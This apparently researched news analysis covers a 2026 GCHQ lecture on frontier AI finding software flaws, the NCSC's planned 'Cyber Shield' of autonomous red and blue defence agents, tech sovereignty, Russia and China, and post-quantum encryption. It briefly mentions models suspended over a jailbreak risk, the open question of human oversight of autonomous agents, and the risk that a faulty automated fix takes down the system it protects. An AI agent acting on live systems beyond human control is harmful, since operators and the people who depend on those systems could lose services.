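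The most concrete danger she described was to software. She said the latest frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, was "rapidly unearthing fault lines" in technologies that people rely on every day. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* linked her remark to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that can find thousands of unknown flaws in common applications. CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI ‘unstoppable force’ with offensive, defensive ramifications* noted that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had also recently reported that models were surpassing earlier benchmarks for finding flaws on their own.

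Events since then support her on this point. In October 2026 the PHP2Shell flaws, in a programming language that many websites use, forced government sites across Europe offline. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the same month that AI searches had found 500 new flaws in some public-sector systems. Late in the year, in the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the agency's head warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, whereas Keast-Butler had given no date in May.

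She also warned briefly that people were turning algorithms into weapons, often just below the threshold of war, and that conflicts "from Ukraine to Iran" were becoming more automated. She said that as AI gains autonomy, everyone has "an intergenerational duty to harness and secure it for good". She did not explain whether "secure" meant protecting AI systems from tampering or keeping them under human control.

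Keast-Butler recalled that the first AI Safety Summit had met at Bletchley in 2023, but she did not discuss the possibility that developers could lose control of their own systems. Her specific examples were all of people using AI against others, or of AI exposing weaknesses in software. The omission is weak evidence of what GCHQ thinks about loss of control, because GCHQ's job is to watch adversaries and protect systems, while testing advanced models is mainly the AI Security Institute's job.

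Keast-Butler was a little more specific about GCHQ's own use of AI than in 2025, when she said that staff had access to language models. She said the agency was now "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations" to improve its algorithms, translate foreign languages and search large amounts of data faster. She described this use as responsible and ethical, but she gave no error rates and did not return to her earlier question about where a human must stay in the loop. That question applies even to translation, because a mistranslated phrase can make an innocent conversation look suspicious.

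She also mentioned new partnerships with frontier AI labs, without naming them. She said GCHQ wanted to bring the latest technology into the intelligence agencies and to use what it knows about security to strengthen products for everyone.

### The national Cyber Shield

The lecture's main news, which Keast-Butler covered in one sentence, was that GCHQ had developed a blueprint for a national cyber defence capability that would "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine speed cyber defence". The security minister, Dan Jarvis, had already announced a "national cyber shield" in April.

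Press coverage gave a five-year horizon that does not appear in the text of her speech. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats* attributed it to briefing details, along with the news that the system would look for threats to critical infrastructure, airlines and telecoms firms. Computer Weekly listed energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services. The Stack asked GCHQ for more information but had received no answer by publication.

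"Machine speed" means acting without waiting for a person. When a human team receives an alert, someone has to read it, work out what is happening and decide whether to disconnect a machine, which can take hours. An AI agent could do this in seconds. In July, the NCSC argued that defenders need this speed because AI had already cut some of the attackers' work from weeks to minutes (Muncaster, 2026, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*).

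The NCSC made that argument in an article by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, who also gave the first real detail of the plan. Cyber Shield would use two kinds of agent. "Red" agents would probe a system for weaknesses, as human testers do now, and "blue" agents would defend it by containing intruders and repairing what the red agents found. Each organisation would control the agents on its own network. Haigh listed six requirements:

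- AI that is reliable and explainable enough for organisations to let it change live systems;
- agents that stay under each organisation's control but can communicate securely and work together nationally;
- automatic discovery and repair of vulnerabilities;
- a way to share warnings between organisations in real time;
- automatic scanning of the internet addresses of critical British systems;
- automatic countermeasures on a national scale, such as blocking known malicious websites.

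The scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Repair is risky because a faulty change can shut down the system it was supposed to protect. For a hospital, losing its records to a bad fix is almost as harmful as losing them to a hacker. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* accepts that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. Attackers can tolerate failed attempts and broken machines that defenders usually can't.

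Haigh gave no timetable and admitted that the project "faces significant delivery challenges". Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, had already called the five-year horizon startling because he expected frontier models to exploit gaps long before the shield was in place. In an alert cited by The Record, GCHQ itself said that AI would probably transform both attack and defence within months, which strengthens his objection. Five years may be realistic for a project this large, but if both official estimates are right, the shield will be ready years after the attacks it is meant to stop have begun.

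Other specialists doubted that it addressed the main problem. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that organisations suffering breaches were mostly failing at basics such as strong passwords and correct settings, and that an AI agent would often not flag these failures. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the results of a national scan. Michael Adjej of Illumio pointed to the cost and to old equipment that nobody can update at machine speed. All three work for security companies and have an interest in what the government buys, but Jepson's point is consistent with the NCSC's finding that the vast majority of attacks use well-known techniques.

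In October, a few days before the Budget, the Treasury announced £60 million for the shield, including a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies. It promised another £70 million for a centre that would use AI to find vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Stan noted that the Treasury did not say when the tools would be in use or how far they would act without human oversight.

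The £60 million is modest for a national system. The second National Cyber Security Programme had £1.3 billion over five years, and one cyber attack in 2025 cost Marks & Spencer nearly £400 million, according to ITPro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system*. But £60 million is probably enough for the first stage, in which the NCSC wants to test the agents with defenders in government and critical sectors. *Cyber Shield* (2026), in the NCSC's annual review for 2026, calls the project a "programme", a step up from Keast-Butler's "blueprint", but there is no public sign yet of a working version.

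### Her case on technological sovereignty

The NCSC describes Cyber Shield as "sovereign" but expects to build it with frontier AI companies, and most of the leading ones are American. In her lecture, Keast-Butler argued that sovereignty is compatible with such partnerships.

She began with Colossus, the wartime codebreaking computer, which the state owned. She said those days were "long gone" in a world of dominant technology companies and "pervasive Chinese technology". Some countries try to stay safe by keeping their data at home and shutting out foreign IT, she said, "but that doesn't work". She defined sovereignty as a nation's "agency, ability and agility" to shape its digital future. It didn't have to mean "made in the UK", as long as the country managed its supply chains, dependencies and data carefully. A country had to be sure of access to its own data and know whom it was trusting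 for the integrity of its technology.

Her argument for this openness applies mainly to ordinary commercial technology, including AI, because GCHQ designs its own encryption for the country's most sensitive secrets. She said that cryptography keeps fighter jets in the air and secures the nuclear deterrent.

Other European governments are moving in the opposite direction. The EU has begun tendering for sovereign cloud services for its institutions, and France is writing its own software to replace American office tools, as ITPro reported. In Britain, a minister said in October that "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". That comes close to rebutting Keast-Butler, but the two could still agree, because the minister objected only to relying "entirely" on foreign technology and Keast-Butler also wanted to support British science and companies. The October package included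 another £60 million for the government's Sovereign AI Fund.

Anthropic's suspension of its Fable and Mythos models supports the case for home-grown technology. According to ITPro, the American company suspended them "for all users" after the US government claimed there was a risk of a jailbreak, a way around the models' safety rules. A British defence system that ran on those models could have lost them without anyone in London having a say. Keeping a second supplier ready, which Keast-Butler could argue is part of managing dependencies, would help less if that supplier were also American, because it would be subject to the same government. She did not say how Britain should deal with that.

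Still, she is right that if Britain used only its own AI, it would probably be defending itself with weaker models than its attackers have.

### Russia, China and the American alliance

Keast-Butler said that Russia was scaling up its "daily hybrid activity" against the UK and Europe, "from the seabed to cyberspace". She said GCHQ was helping to protect cables and pipelines around Britain, disrupt the smuggling of Western technology and counter "reckless sabotage and assassination attempts". In 2024 she had said only that Russia was "seemingly" co-ordinating physical attacks. She again gave no examples, but SecurityWeek's *UK Cyberspying Chief Calls AI ‘an Unstoppable Force’ and Warns About Russia* reported that authorities in Sweden, Poland, Denmark and Norway had accused hackers linked to Russia of targeting infrastructure such as power plants and dams. She also cited new intelligence that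 almost half a million Russian soldiers had died in the war in Ukraine, but did not explain how GCHQ or its partners reached that number.

Keast-Butler said China was now "a tech superpower" and understood the value of data, which AI could turn into intelligence ever faster. Both China and Russia were investing heavily in space. She did not repeat her 2024 statement that China was GCHQ's top priority, and she spent longer on Russia, though this is weak evidence of how the agency divides its resources. Her warning of a "narrowing window" for Britain and its allies to stay ahead was about technology and data in general, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The U.K.’s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China*, presented it as a warning about their lead over China and Russia. She did not say how long the window would stay open.

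The lecture fell in the 80th year of UKUSA, the agreement under which GCHQ and the US National Security Agency (NSA) share intelligence. Keast-Butler called the partnership "fundamental" to the security of both countries. She did not mention the political strain between London and Washington under President Trump, which SecurityWeek and The Stack both brought up. The Stack thought she was making a point when she added that intelligence ties with European partners "continue to deepen". That may read too much into the remark, since such speeches normally praise European allies.

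By contrast, she said, the partnerships between Britain's adversaries were strained and "plagued with distrust". Seven months earlier she had warned that hostile states were cooperating. The two statements are compatible, but in May she stressed the weakness of that cooperation more than its danger.

### Passkeys and quantum computing

Her one practical instruction to the public was to replace passwords with passkeys. A passkey is a secret key that a phone or computer stores and uses to prove its owner's identity. The website never receives the secret, so criminals can't use a fake login page to trick people into typing it in. She also told wider society to make cyber security "ten times more urgent".

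Her advice on quantum computing was mainly for businesses. She said that as a mathematician she had always known practical quantum technology to be a decade away, but that this had changed. Quantum sensors already worked, and GCHQ was helping to develop ones that could detect missile launches. Quantum computers would follow, and would do in seconds what now takes years. That speedup applies only to certain kinds of problem, including breaking today's encryption.

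GCHQ pioneered public key cryptography in the 1970s, and the technique still protects online shopping. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible for ordinary computers to reverse. A large quantum computer could reverse the most common ones. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these with calculations that such a computer should not be able to reverse. Companies have a reason to switch before one exists, because a spy can copy encrypted data now and read it later.

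Keast-Butler asked businesses to meet the NCSC's timetable, which runs for ten years from 2025. According to one survey that ITPro cited, 90% of companies were not prepared.

### December 2026

Keast-Butler has said little in public since the lecture. On 2 December she commented on Paul Chichester's appointment as Tech Fellow, saying that his experience "in both cyber defence and offence" would be invaluable. Martin reported that Chichester had worked in both for 25 years before he helped to found the NCSC as its Director of Operations. Jonathon Ellison, previously its Director for National Resilience, succeeded him there. GCHQ did not connect the new post with Cyber Shield, but a system of red and blue agents will need people who understand both attack and defence.

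The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that somebody had discovered a new weakness in encryption "currently in use". He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). The NCSC had learned of the weakness from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said there was "no immediate threat" and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

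He also said the discovery was separate from research Anthropic had published that week, which described a theoretical quantum attack on the standards due to replace today's encryption. He referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA. The day before, the NSA had said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some encryption in use. If this discovery was one of them, it is an example of what Keast-Butler had said in May about frontier AI and the technologies society relies on.

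The discovery gives companies another reason to follow her advice on post-quantum cryptography. She had based her case on future quantum computers, but if the weakness can be exploited without one, part of today's encryption is less safe than she suggested. The public can't judge this while the details remain secret.

The NCSC kept its timetable, which says organisations should move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional" and rejected the excuse that quantum computers capable of breaking encryption may never be built. He also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. That share is high even though most companies in a survey were unprepared, because a few large technology companies carry much of the traffic and can update their services automatically. Companies'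 own older systems will probably take much longer to update.
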